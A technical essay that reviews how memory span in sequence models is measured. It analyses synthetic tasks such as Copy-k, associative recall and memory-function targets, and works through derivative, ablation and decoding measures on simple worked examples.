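# Testing measures of memory length in sequence models against synthetic tasks

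## What does it mean to know a model's true memory span?

A sequence model is a neural network that takes in an ordered series of inputs, such as words, sensor readings or an agent's observations in a game, and produces outputs that can depend on earlier inputs. The number of steps between an input and an output it affects is the *lag*. The model's memory span is, loosely, how far back that dependence goes, and interpretability researchers have proposed several measures of it. A natural way to check a measure is to train a model on an artificial task whose answer lies at a fixed lag, and see whether the measured span matches that lag.

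Model families differ in how they use past inputs. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a vector of fixed size, and at each step computes a new state from the old one and the newest input. It can use only the information about the past that this vector holds. A state space model also keeps a fixed-size state, but updates it by a more structured rule, often a linear one, designed to preserve information over long stretches. *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes both as compression, because one vector has to represent a growing history, so distant or rare events can fade. A transformer uses attention instead of a running summary. For each output, it computes a weighted mixture of the inputs in a context window, so an input 500 steps back is as directly reachable as the latest one, provided the window is that long. However, the compute needed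 for standard attention grows with the square of the window's length.

In a linear recurrence, the influence of a past input fades according to an exact formula. Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, show that repeated application of the state update determines how strongly each past input affects the output. If each step multiplies the state by 0.9, an input ten steps back has about 35% of its original strength, and an input fifty steps back has about 0.5%. The influence never reaches zero, so the memory has no definite cutoff. The strength of each past input's effect, listed by lag, is called the *influence profile*. The average lag in this profile, weighted by strength, is 9, but other ways of summarising the profile would also be reasonable.

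People want the single number anyway, mostly for practical reasons such as choosing how much history to feed a model. The usual method is trial and error. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) reports a sweep over context lengths of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, which found small gains from longer contexts and led to a choice of 32, although longer contexts take more time to train and can make training unstable. Sweeps can also mislead. Nguyen and colleagues describe how Chronos, a pre-trained forecasting model, predicted a winter peak in electricity demand. Its error stayed flat for histories shorter than about 90 days, then dropped sharply once the window reached the previous winter's peak, roughly 275 to 302 days back. A sweep of only 30, 60 and 90 days would have suggested that longer histories didn't help.

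The other uses are comparison and auditing. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues propose their measure, Temporal Range (an average lag weighted by how sensitive the output is to each past input), for agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). If an agent has a long range but does well on a task that can nearly be solved from the present observation alone, they suggest a simpler architecture or a shorter context. If an agent has a short range and does badly on a task that needs memory, they suggest more memory capacity or longer training sequences. Both recommendations assume that the measured range reflects a property of the agent and is not an artefact of the measure.

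### Four things "memory length" can name

Suppose the input is a stream of random digits and the correct output is always the digit from three steps ago. An engineer builds a small recurrent network by hand to solve this task. Its state is a row of seven slots. Each new digit enters the first slot and pushes the others along, so the state always holds the digits at lags 0 to 6. The network scores all ten possible digits, adding 1 point for the digit at lag 3 and 0.1 points for the digit at lag 5, and outputs the digit with the highest score. The digit at lag 3 always scores highest, so the network never makes a mistake.

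| Span | What it is | In this network |
|---|---|---|
| Required span | The longest lag that the task's correct answer depends on | 3 |
| Used span | How far back the inputs lie that in fact change the model's output | 5 |
| Retained span | How far back someone could still decode the inputs from the model's state | 6 |
| Allowed span | The longest lag the architecture permits, whatever the weights | No fixed limit |

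The last row has no limit because a recurrent network with different weights could retain the first digit forever. A transformer with a context of 16 inputs could solve the same task, and its allowed span would be 15.

Even in a network this simple, the used span depends on what counts as the output. The digit at lag 5 changes the scores but never changes which option scores highest, so someone who looks only at the network's final choices would put the used span at 3. A measure based on scores and a measure based on choices can therefore disagree about a model whose workings are fully known, without either being wrong.

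Published terms do not match these four, and they vary between papers. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Ma and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. It separates an agent's *context length* (the history it takes as input) from its *policy memory length* (the smallest number of recent observations and actions needed to determine what it will do next), and distinguishes both from the memory lengths of the task. It gives a recurrent agent an infinite context length. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) gives the same agent a context length of 1, because the agent processes one step at a time, and calls anything recalled from beyond the context "long-term" memory. A recurrent agent that recalls the previous step therefore shows long-term memory, while a transformer with a 100-step context that recalls something from 90 steps ago shows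 short-term memory. These definitions are coherent, but "long-term" in them is not a distance that can be compared across architectures.

Both papers count the current step, so memory length is one more than lag. A task that needs only the present observation has length 1, and one that needs the input from k steps ago has lag k but length k + 1.

### The argument behind a synthetic test

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two things that "ground truth" can mean when researchers test explanations of a model. It can mean the features that generate the correct label, or the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationship. Required span is ground truth of the former sort, and whoever designs the task knows it for free. Used span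 is ground truth of the latter sort, and it is what most of the measures are after. A synthetic test needs an argument to get from one to the other. For Copy-k, the task whose correct output at each step is the input from exactly k steps earlier, it runs like this:

1. **Task.** A model can answer correctly only by using the input at lag k.
2. **Success.** The trained model answers correctly.
3. **Use.** So the model uses the input at lag k, and no other.
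4. **Measure.** So a sound measure of used span must return k.

The task and success premises imply that the model uses the input at lag k, but not that it uses only that input. The hand-built network above satisfies both premises and also responds to the digit at lag 5.

**The task premise** fails when a model can get the answer another way. Repeat First, a task from the POPGym benchmark of memory problems for agents, rewards the agent at every step for naming the first thing it observed, in games of up to 831 steps. The required span appears to grow to 830. Ni and colleagues point out that a memory length of 2 is enough, because the agent can name the first observation once and then keep repeating its own previous action. The information is carried forward by the agent's actions, not its memory. Correlated inputs cause a similar problem, because a model can reconstruct an old value from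 newer ones. *Empirical Analysis of Limits for Memory Distance in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) therefore uses random numbers as inputs. It also varies sequence length at random, because if every sequence has the same length, a network can count from the start, store the one item it will need and ignore the rest. That item is still at the same lag from the answer, but the network never has to be able to look back that far from an arbitrary moment, which Copy-k requires.

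**The success premise** fails when a model hasn't learned the task. A model that hasn't learned to copy from ten steps back may not be using the input from that step, in which case a measure that returns 10 would be wrong. The four architectures that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained on Copy-10 reached only 0.41 to 0.52 on a scale where 1 is the best normalised return. In *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025) state this condition explicitly for networks that pass information between the nodes of a graph, where distance in hops corresponds to lag. They argue that a trained network's range approaches the task's range as its validation error approaches zero. In their experiment, the deeper networks did approach the task's range. The shallow ones could not reach the distant nodes, and they had both larger errors and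 the wrong range.

The use premise fails when a model solves the task but also responds to inputs the task doesn't require. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect this in practice. A recurrent model that used only a recent window of inputs, no longer than its training sequences, should handle longer sequences reasonably well. Many don't, and the paper links this failure to outputs that depend too heavily on the earliest inputs.

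Results on the pole-balancing task CartPole are harder to interpret. The current observation contains nearly everything the agent needs, yet Temporal Range is about 2 steps for one recurrent network (a GRU) and about 10 for another (Long Expressive Memory, or LEM), and both balance the pole almost perfectly. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues conclude that LEM actually relies on a longer history. They may be right, but the figure of 10 comes from the measure being tested, so we can't tell from it alone whether LEM uses more history than it needs or the measure overestimates how much it uses.

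**The measure premise** is the one the experimenter set out to test. It can fail because the measure poorly estimates the model's dependence on each input, or because the measure correctly computes something other than the longest lag.

If a measure returns 14 on Copy-3, any of the four premises could be at fault, and the score alone doesn't show which. Research on explanation methods met this problem earlier. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that when an explanation looks wrong, a single visual inspection can't show whether the method failed or correctly exposed a fault in the model. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites experiments in which deep networks did not necessarily use the important features that the experimenters had built into synthetic data. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes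 how to isolate the measure's errors by taking the ground truth directly from a transparent model. For memory span, that could be a hand-built model like the seven-slot network, whose used span is known without inferring it from the task. But people want these measures for large trained networks, and a measure that succeeds on a shift register may not succeed on those.

### Three grades of success

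"The measure tracks the true lag" can mean at least three things, some harder to achieve than others. The measure might put tasks in the right *order*, scoring Copy-10 higher than Copy-3. It might have the right *slope*, rising by one step for each extra step of true lag. Or it might return the right *value*, the lag itself.

The hand-built network shows how a measure can put lags in the right order and still get their values wrong. Suppose the true lag k varies and we score the network by its average lag, weighting each input by the points it contributes. If the stray 0.1 points always go to the digit two steps beyond the correct one, the average is k + 0.18, so the slope is exactly right and the value is slightly too high. A measure that counts the current step returns k + 1, which is also off by a constant, and anyone who knows the convention can correct for it. If the network instead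 has a longer row of slots and the stray points always go to the digit at lag 20, the average becomes 0.91k + 1.8, which is 4.5 for Copy-3 and 10.9 for Copy-10. The order is still right, but the slope is too shallow, and the size of the error depends on k. In general, if a share p of the total influence sits at the correct lag and the rest sits at other lags that don't change with k, the slope of the average is p. Checking the order is therefore a very weak test of an average, because any p above zero passes it, while only p = 1 gives the right value at every lag.

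A measure can also miss the required span when there is no stray influence. If the correct output is the mean of the current input and the previous k, the required span is k but the average lag is k/2. Bamberger and colleagues give a more extreme example on a line of nodes. Their task applies a local averaging step five times, so the answer depends on nodes up to five hops away, but most of the weight is on nearby nodes and the true average range is 1.33 hops. Their measure is designed to report this average, so a result of 5 would be an error. Tasks with more averaging steps do have a longer average range, but the range grows more and more slowly as steps are added. Copy-k is unusual because a perfect solution puts all the influence at one lag, which makes the average and longest lags equal. This makes Copy-k a convenient test, but a measure that returns k on it may not find the longest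 lag in general.

Someone comparing two tasks or architectures may need only the order of the scores, but someone setting a context length needs the value in steps. For LEM, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report a Temporal Range of 10.6 on Copy-1 and 16.6 on Copy-10. The order is right, but the score rises by only about two-thirds of a step for each extra step of lag. An engineer who sized the context from the Copy-1 score would keep about twelve inputs where two are enough, which wastes some compute. Treating 1.33 as a cutoff on the five-hop task would be worse, because it would discard inputs that the answer depends on.

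## Which synthetic tasks have a known memory span?

Most synthetic memory tasks are less simple than Copy-k, which has a single lag. Researchers designed them to compare architectures, which only requires that one model do better than another. Testing a measure of memory length requires knowing what number the measure should return, and several popular tasks have no single correct number.

The table lists the usual versions of these tasks. The last column gives the minimum information, in bits, that a fixed-size state must carry. A symbol drawn from n equally likely symbols contains log₂ n bits.

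| Task | Input | Correct output | Lag | Bits to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-k | A stream of random symbols | At every step, the symbol from k steps earlier | k | k·log₂ n |
| Copying task | m random symbols, then B blanks, a trigger and m − 1 more blanks | Blanks, then the m symbols in order, starting at the trigger | B + m | m·log₂ n |
| Variable-delay copying | The same, with the trigger at a random step | The same | Different in each sequence | m·log₂ n |
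| Selective copying | m symbols scattered among distractors, then a trigger | The m symbols in order | Different for each symbol | m·log₂ n |
| Associative recall | p key-value pairs, then one or more keys as queries | The value paired with each queried key | Different for each query | p·log₂ n for the values, plus the keys |
| Repeat First | A stream of random symbols | At step t, the first symbol | t − 1 | log₂ n |

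### Bits to hold and time to hold

*CogScale* (Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut, 2026), a suite of 14 small tasks for trying out new architectures with little compute, calls Copy-k "postcasting". Its easier setting has 3 symbols and a delay of 5 steps, and its harder one has 8 symbols and a delay of 15 steps. On the harder setting, two established recurrent networks, the GRU and the LSTM, made almost no errors with about 10,000 parameters. Mamba, a recent state space model, got 30% of the symbols wrong at that size. The lag itself is therefore probably not why the reinforcement-learning agents did so poorly on Copy-10.

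In copy-k, a longer lag also means more to remember, because at every step the model must keep the last k symbols for later use. Between the two *CogScale* settings, the load grows from about 8 to about 45 bits. If a model fails at the harder setting, the failure alone doesn't show whether the model can't reach back 15 steps or can't hold 45 bits.

The copying task mostly separates how long a model must remember from how many bits it must remember. With a string of m = 3 symbols and B = 4 blanks before the trigger, the input might be C A B, four blanks, the trigger and two more blanks. The correct output is seven blanks followed by C A B. The sequence has B + 2m = 10 steps, and each symbol comes out B + m = 7 steps after it went in. The string length and alphabet size set the number of bits, and increasing B lengthens the delay without adding bits.

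*Depth Enables Long-Term Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ziv, 2019) varies the number of bits to be remembered and the delay separately. Earlier work typically used 10 symbols from an alphabet of 8, which is 30 bits, and even single-layer recurrent networks could hold that for 1,000 steps or more. Ziv used 30 symbols from an alphabet of 32, which is 150 bits, and tested delays of up to 1,500 steps. Some of the smaller, shallower networks then failed at every nonzero delay, the shortest of which was 50 steps. The longest delay a network can handle therefore means little unless the number of bits is also reported.

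Ziv's second experiment removes the delay (B = 0) and lengthens the string from 30 symbols to as many as 200. It is meant to test capacity alone, but the lag still equals the string length m, so the time each symbol must be held grows from 30 to 200 steps while the load grows from 150 to 1,000 bits. Keeping the lag constant would require shortening the delay by one step for every symbol added to the string.

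The blanks also make accuracy over all steps misleading. With m = 10 and B = 1,000, a network that outputs only blanks is right on 1,010 of 1,020 steps, or 99%, without remembering anything. Ziv avoids this by counting accuracy only over the last m steps, where a network must exceed 99% to pass. A measure of memory length needs the same restriction, because an average over every output would mostly describe steps with nothing to recall. Even at the recall steps, the correct output depends on both the symbol B + m steps back and the trigger, which is at most m − 1 steps back, so the average lag in a flawless model can be less than B + m.

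### When the lag changes from answer to answer

The copying task goes back to 1990s work on the LSTM. Because its delay is fixed, a network can solve it with the delay built into its weights. Henaff, Szlam and LeCun (2016) constructed such a network by hand in *Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks*. It rotates its stored symbols at every step, at several different speeds, which makes them unreadable during the delay. The rotations realign after exactly B + m steps, and the symbols then become readable one after another in the right order.

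If the trigger comes at a random step, a network can't solve the task with a clock set to a fixed delay. In the version that Henaff and colleagues describe, the lag can be anything from m + 1 to m + B, and they knew of no explicit solution by a simple recurrent network whose size stays bounded as the delay grows. The lag is still known exactly for each sequence, but it varies between sequences, so an experimenter has to compute the measure for each sequence and compare it with that sequence's lag. This is in some ways a better test than a fixed delay. The score should change when the trigger moves, even though the weights stay the same, so a measure that always returned the same number for a given model would fail.

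In selective copying, the lag differs even between symbols in the same sequence. Suppose the symbols to remember are at steps 2, 3 and 9, the trigger is at step 12, and recall begins at step 13. The three lags are 11, 11 and 6. In *mGRADE*, Torchet, Metzner and colleagues (2026) argue that purely convolutional networks and state space models with a fixed update rule can't do this kind of selective remembering, since they treat an input according to its lag and not its content. Because the task varies the lags, a model that does succeed will have a broad influence profile when averaged over many sequences, even if each answer draws on one remembered symbol.

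Associative recall has the same problem and another one. Suppose the input is K 4 B 7 T 2, followed by the query B. The correct answer, 7, is three steps back, but the model also has to find the matching key, four steps back. The answer depends on the other keys too, as far back as the first, because swapping K and B would change it to 4. An experimenter who measures influence by replacing inputs could correctly detect all of these dependencies, so the value's lag of 3 would be the wrong number to compare the result with.

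Current work mostly uses a version of associative recall with several queries. *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) describes this version as having a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, compared with about 50 in the standard task. One setting in the paper has 64 key-value pairs in a sequence of 256 tokens. If all tokens are equally likely, a model must hold about 830 bits for the values alone, for at most 255 steps. The task is therefore better for testing measures of how much a model remembers, such as effective state-size (an estimate of how much state a layer uses to carry the past forward), than measures of how far back it remembers.

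Whether a model learns the task depends heavily on tuning. In more than 3,000 training runs, Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Transformers did well across a wide range of learning rates, which control how far each training update moves the weights. Mamba scored near zero at most learning rates and nearly perfectly at a few, which an earlier comparison had missed. Transformers needed two layers to solve the task, while a well-tuned Mamba needed only one. So a failed run is weak evidence about what an architecture can remember, and someone who wants a trained model with a known lag may have to search for settings that produce one.

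Repeat First is the opposite of associative recall because the model has to remember very little, but for a long time. The lag is 0 at the first step and grows by one at every step, so it is t − 1 at step t. It averages 415 over a game of 831 steps, but would average less in a shorter game. A measure can be compared with the lag at each step, provided the model doesn't get the answer by repeating its own last action.

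The adding problem, another old task, also needs very little storage. Each input is a random number with a flag. Exactly two flags are on, and the target at the end is the sum of the two flagged numbers. The lags from those numbers to the output vary from sequence to sequence. Henaff and colleagues show that a network with a single hidden unit solves the task at any length by keeping a running total. After the second flagged number, the network's state holds only the sum, so nobody could decode the two numbers from it, although the output depends on both.

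Some newer suites are more realistic but have no definite lag. In *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models*, Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026) consider associative recall with several queries too simple because keys and values alternate regularly. Their benchmark, SelectivBench, generates sequences from an artificial grammar, a set of rules for which symbol may follow which. Several hidden states can look the same in the input, so the model must use context to tell them apart. Irregular gaps filled with distractors make this harder. Experimenters can adjust the complexity of the grammar and the gaps, but how far back the decisive context lies depends on the rules and varies within a sequence. The benchmark is therefore not much help in checking whether a measure recovers a known lag, though it is suitable for ranking architectures.

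### Targets that fix a whole influence profile

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Investigation of Sequence Modeling Theory using Controllable Memory Functions*, construct the target from the profile. They choose a weight ρ(s) for every lag s and, in the simplest case, define the target at step t as the weighted sum of all inputs so far:

y(t) = Σ ρ(s)·x(t − s), summed over s from 0 to t

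The list of weights ρ is the memory function. If the input s steps back changes by a small amount, the target changes by ρ(s) times that amount, so ρ is also the influence profile of a perfect solution. The benchmark has four forms. In each, raising a parameter α between 0 and 1 lengthens the memory, either directly or through a scale μ that grows with α. T is the sequence length.

| Form | ρ(s) | Shape |
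|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−s/μ) | Each step back multiplies the weight by the same factor |
| Polynomial | (1 + s)^(−1/μ) | The weight drops fast at first, then more and more slowly |
| Impulse | 1 at s = μ, otherwise 0 | All the weight is at one lag |
| Airy | Ai(40·(s/T − α/2)), set to 0 where the argument reaches 20 | Weights swing between positive and negative up to a lag of about αT/2, then die away |

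Ai is the Airy function, a function from physics that oscillates on one side of zero and fades on the other. The impulse form is Copy-k with real numbers in place of symbols. The exponential form with μ = 9.5 multiplies the weight by 0.9 at each step, like the fading recurrence in the opening section, so an average-lag measure should return 9 in a long sequence. The longest lag with any weight spans the whole sequence. An experimenter can use a target like this to check whether a measure averages correctly over many lags, which Copy-k can't test because it puts all the weight on one lag.

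In the experiments, the influence profile on any one sequence does not match ρ exactly, because Jiang and colleagues pass both the inputs and the sum through tanh, a function that flattens large values. A small change to an input near 2 therefore has only about 7% of the effect of the same change to an input near 0. Averaging over many sequences should remove most of the difference, since the inputs at every lag come from the same distribution.

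Four single-layer architectures were trained on these targets: an LSTM, a state space model (S4D), a temporal convolutional network (which applies stacked filters to a long window of past inputs) and a Transformer. As the impulse moved further back, the losses of the LSTM and S4D rose quickly. The number of training steps the LSTM needed to reach a given error also rose steeply, in line with earlier theory that training time grows exponentially with the lag in linear recurrent models. The reported losses are the best of several random starts, so one unlucky run can't explain the rise. The losses of the convolutional network and the Transformer stayed roughly level, although the convolutional network's results varied a lot between starts.

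The comparison is uneven because sequences were 1,024 steps long for the first three architectures and 128 for the Transformer. The impulse never goes beyond half the sequence, so the Transformer's flat curve covers lags only up to 64, while the LSTM's rising curve extends to 512. The learning rate was the same at every lag, and given what Okpekpe and Orvieto found, better tuning might move the point of failure to longer lags. Still, an LSTM with a high loss on an impulse at lag 500 may never have learned to use that input, so a measure that returns a memory length of 40 could be correct.

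Among the decaying forms, the LSTM and S4D kept a low loss on every exponential target, while their loss on polynomial targets rose with α. But even the polynomial targets depend mostly on the current input. The largest μ in those experiments is 0.3, which makes the weights (1 + s)^(−3.33), so the current input carries about 87% of the total weight and the average lag is 0.23 steps. The exponential targets, scaled to have the same total weight, have an average lag of at most 0.15 steps. The recurrent models struggled with the small remaining influence of distant inputs. Testing a span measure with these forms would require much larger values of μ.

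### When the lag is really known

A task's stated lag is a reliable measure of the memory it requires only if a model can't score well by using inputs from other lags. For this, the inputs must first be independent of each other. Suppose each input is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise, scaled so that the variance stays constant, and the target is the input from 10 steps back. The correlation between neighbouring inputs is 0.9, so a model that uses the input from 9 steps back explains 0.9² = 81% of the target's variance. A model that is off by two steps explains 66%, and one that combines the inputs from 9 and 11 steps back, without using the correct one, explains about 90%. With independent inputs, all three figures would be zero. Jiang and colleagues use independent random numbers, which is one reason their impulse target is a clean test.

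An exact answer requires the input at lag 10 even when the inputs are correlated, because of the noise. But nobody trains a model to give exact answers on real-valued targets. If the experimenter accepts any model that explains at least 80% of the variance, the correct value for the span an accepted model uses could be 9, 10 or 11.

The information must also appear only once. The Flip-Flop task, which Torchet and colleagues use, can violate this condition. Its sequences consist of instructions to write, read or ignore, each followed by a 0 or a 1, and the symbol after a "read" must be the value that followed the latest "write". In the sequence write 1, read 1, ignore 0, read, the correct continuation is 1. The written value is five steps before the final "read". But the same value also follows the earlier "read", only three steps back, and a model that copies it from there is always right.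 The lag back to the latest "write" is therefore the required lag only if there is no other "read" in between. Associative recall has the same weakness if a key-value pair can occur twice.

A fixed schedule is also a problem because a model that counts steps may not need the trigger, so the experimenter can't tell whether the trigger belongs in the influence profile. Randomizing the delay avoids this.

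Finally, the model has to beat random guessing by a wide margin, and the error from guessing rises with the number of symbols. Bendi-Ouis and colleagues report that the LSTM does worse on the harder setting of their copying task, with an error of 0.84 in its best runs, compared with 0.57 on the easier setting. Random guessing gives an error of 0.67 with the easier setting's 3 symbols and 0.875 with the harder setting's 8. The LSTM's average errors were between 0.65 and 0.67 on the easier setting and 0.87 on the harder one, so it was essentially guessing on both, and most of the apparent decline comes from the larger number of symbols.

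Uniform guessing can also be too weak a baseline. In their harder associative recall task, with 7 pairs and 16 symbols, uniform guessing gives an error of 0.94. A model that stores which values appeared, but not their keys, can pick one of those values at random and get an error between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on whether values may repeat. The best run of xLSTM, a newer relative of the LSTM, had an error of 0.85, and the best run of any model had 0.67. Transformers solve larger versions of the task in Okpekpe and Orvieto's experiments, so the small training set of 1,000 sequences may explain the high errors here. Since none of these models reliably retrieves the right value, the lag of that value is a poor measure of how far back their memory extends.

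## What do the measures of memory length compute?

An experimenter can measure how far back a trained model's memory reaches in four main ways: differentiate the output with respect to past inputs, alter past inputs and run the model again, train a decoder to recover past inputs from the hidden state, or read decay rates from the weights or gates. In the table, y(t) is the output at step t, x(t − k) is the input k steps earlier, and h(t) is the hidden state.

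| Method | What it computes for lag k | Span it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | The size of ∂y(t)/∂x(t − k) | Used span, for tiny changes to the input |
| Removal or replacement | The distance between y(t) on the true inputs and y(t) after altering the input at lag k, or every input from lag k back | Used span, for that particular alteration |
| Decoders | How accurately a trained function of h(t) predicts x(t − k) | Retained span |
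| Weights and gates | The product of the k factors that have multiplied the state since x(t − k) arrived | Retained span, if information survives only through these factors |

Each method gives one number per lag. Reducing these numbers to a single memory length requires choosing a summary, such as the average lag or the lag where the numbers fall below a threshold.

The fading recurrence from the opening section, whose state is a single number, is enough to show how much these choices matter:

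h(t) = 0.9·h(t − 1) + x(t)

The output is h(t), and the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. This model is fully known, yet defensible figures for its memory length range from 1 to 29.

### Derivatives of the output

Substituting the update rule into itself gives h(t) = x(t) + 0.9·x(t − 1) + 0.81·x(t − 2) + …, so the derivative of the output with respect to the input at lag k is 0.9^k. These weights sum to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the weights multiplied by their lags sum to 0.9/(1 − 0.9)² = 90, so the average lag is 90/10 = 9 steps. Leaving out the current input reduces the first sum by 1 but doesn't change the second, because its lag is 0, so the average becomes 90/9 = 10. Temporal Range is a measure of this kind, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues average each input's derivatives over several later outputs, which changes the result again.

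For a linear recurrence with a larger state, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give the derivative as Q·A^k·C, where C writes the input into the state, A updates the state once per step and Q reads the output from it. If the inputs and outputs have several components, this is a matrix, and the experimenter has to reduce it to one number with a matrix norm. The choice of norm affects the average lag. Suppose a model copies two inputs from lag 1 to its two outputs, and adds one of the inputs from lag 11 to one of those outputs. The spectral norm, which is the most a matrix can stretch any unit vector, gives both lags a weight of 1, so the average lag is 6. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, gives weights of 1.41 and 1, so the average is 5.1. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mostly use the Frobenius norm and list this dependence among their measure's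 limitations.

A more serious problem is that a derivative describes only very small changes. This makes no difference in a linear model, where the derivative is the same everywhere, but it can matter a great deal in a network with saturating units. Consider a model whose inputs are always 1 or −1:

y(t) = tanh(10·x(t − 10)) + 0.001·x(t − 1)

The tanh function is steep near zero but almost flat at 10 and −10, where this model always operates, so the derivative with respect to the distant input is about 0.00000008. The derivative with respect to the recent input is 0.001, about 12,000 times larger, so the average lag weighted by the derivatives is 1.0007. But flipping the distant input changes the output by 2, while flipping the recent one changes it by 0.002. Weighting the lags by these changes instead gives an average of 9.99.

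The derivative is correct that moving the distant input from 1 to 1.01 has almost no effect, but the model never receives an input of 1.01, so this has no bearing on how it behaves. The derivative may often be similarly uninformative for trained networks that store symbols, because pushing a unit into the flat part of its range protects the stored value from small disturbances. Averaging the derivative over all values between −1 and 1 would fix this example, but would require evaluating the model on inputs it was never trained on.

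### Removing or replacing past inputs

If we run the 0.9 model on only its last m inputs, starting from a state of zero, the output loses exactly 0.9^m·h(t − m). The last m inputs have 1 − 0.9^m of the total weight. This share first exceeds 95% at m = 29, since 0.9^28 is 0.052 and 0.9^29 is 0.047, so the window needs 29 inputs, with the oldest at lag 28.

The figure depends on how much error is tolerated. Keeping 99% of the influence takes 44 inputs, and each halving of the tolerated error adds six or seven more. The figure also depends on how the experimenter scores the error. The error's typical size is 0.9^m times the typical size of the output, but its variance is 0.81^m times the output's variance. Preserving 95% of the variance therefore takes only 15 inputs.

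*Dynamical Kernel Attention* (2026) makes the tolerance explicit for a form of attention in which influence fades at a fixed rate μ per step. To keep the error below a level proportional to ε, the window must cover (1/μ)·log(c/ε) steps, where c depends on the model's parameters. An engineer can therefore calculate the window length before seeing any input. The paper also defines a "memory length", 1/(1 − e^(−2μ)), which doesn't involve ε. For a decay factor of 0.9 per step, it is 5.3 steps.

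This family includes window ablation and Effective Remembrance. Window ablation runs a trained model on only its last m inputs to see how small m can get before performance falls. Effective Remembrance compares the model's output distributions with and without the early context.

Experimenters can also disturb the past without removing it. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) gave two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, between 0 and 1,024 tokens of preceding text and measured how well they predicted the next 30. Each test used the preceding text once in its true order and once shuffled, to separate the effect of word order from the effect of which words had occurred. The aim was to study language, but the same procedure measures a model's used span. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) studied LSTM language models and found that local word order mattered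 only within the most recent 20 tokens. Chien, Zhang and Honey summarised that study in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020), putting the limit for precise word order at 50 tokens and the limit for any effect of context at about 200. So we could reasonably say that these LSTM models have a memory of 20, 50 or 200 tokens, depending on what the experimenter disturbs.

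Chien and colleagues measured the effect of replacement on the hidden state instead of the output. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, split each at ", and", and fed the second half to an LSTM once after its real first half and once after a random passage from elsewhere in the novel. Any difference in a unit's activation during the shared second half must come from the earlier text. They defined a unit's timescale as the time this difference takes to fall to half its initial size. In the 0.9 model, the difference shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step and drops below half after 7 steps.

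About 70% of the 635 LSTM units analysed had timescales under 3 words, and about 13% had timescales over 7. But when the split came at a full stop, most timescales fell to nearly zero. The timescale therefore depends on both the unit and the text, and an LSTM tested only across sentence boundaries would appear to have almost no memory. The long timescales seem to matter for the output. Switching off ten long-timescale units reduced accuracy on the last words of sentences but not overall, although the paper describes this test as preliminary.

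The error also depends on what replaces the missing inputs. Suppose the inputs to the 0.9 model had an average of 5 instead of 0, still with a variance of 1. The state would settle near 50 and typically vary by about 2.3. Keeping the last ten inputs and replacing everything earlier with zeros would shift the output by about 17, but replacing it with fives would cause a typical error of only 0.8. Most of the error from using zeros comes from giving the model an input history unlike those it normally receives, not from losing information about particular inputs.

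Retraining the model on truncated or altered contexts would make such contexts familiar to it. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) compared this with altering the context only at test time and found significant differences, especially in experiments that kept only certain parts of speech. However, retraining produces a different model, so it measures how much useful information an altered context contains, but not how far back the original model used its context.

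### Decoding past inputs from the state

Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2023), in *Memory of recurrent networks*, define recall at lag k as the share of the variance of x(t − k) that the best linear function of the state can recover, a quantity also known as R². For the 0.9 model, we first need the variance of the state, v. Each update multiplies the variance by 0.81 and adds 1, so in the long run v = 0.81·v + 1, which gives v = 1/0.19, or about 5.3. The covariance between the state and the input at lag k is 0.9^k. R² is the square of the correlation, which is the squared covariance divided by both variances:

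R² at lag k = (0.9^k)² / (1 × 1/0.19) = 0.19·0.81^k

*A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2018) gives the general formula for the best linear decoder, which multiplies the state by the inverse of its covariance matrix and then by its covariance with the input being recovered. Here, the best linear guess at x(t − k) is 0.19·0.9^k·h(t).

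Recall is 19% at lag 0, 6.6% at lag 5 and 2.3% at lag 10. Even the current input, which affects the output more than any other, is mostly unrecoverable because the state mixes it with all earlier inputs. An input can therefore strongly affect the output and still be poorly recalled.

Memory capacity is recall added up over all lags, which here is 0.19/(1 − 0.81) = 1. The total would also be 1 if the decay factor were 0.5 or 0.99, because a slower decay spreads the same total over more lags. Ballarin and colleagues explain that for linear networks with uncorrelated inputs, memory capacity equals the number of dimensions in the state, except in degenerate cases. A capacity of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the model remembers one step back. The value also depends on which lags are included. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) starts the sum at lag 1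 and stops at twice the number of units, which gives 0.28 for this model.

The state size, another amount, is also 1 because h(t) is a single number. The effective state-size is 1 too, because the effect of an input j steps back on the output i steps ahead is 0.9^i × 0.9^j, and a matrix of such products has rank 1.

Low recall can also reflect a weak decoder. Suppose the factor is 0.5 instead of 0.9 and the inputs are always 1 or −1. Linear recall at lag 3 is only 1.2%. But the sign of the state matches the sign of the newest input, because the contributions of all earlier inputs add up to less than 1 in magnitude. A decoder can read the newest input from the sign, subtract it, double the remainder to get the previous state, and repeat. This recovers every past input perfectly until numerical precision runs out.

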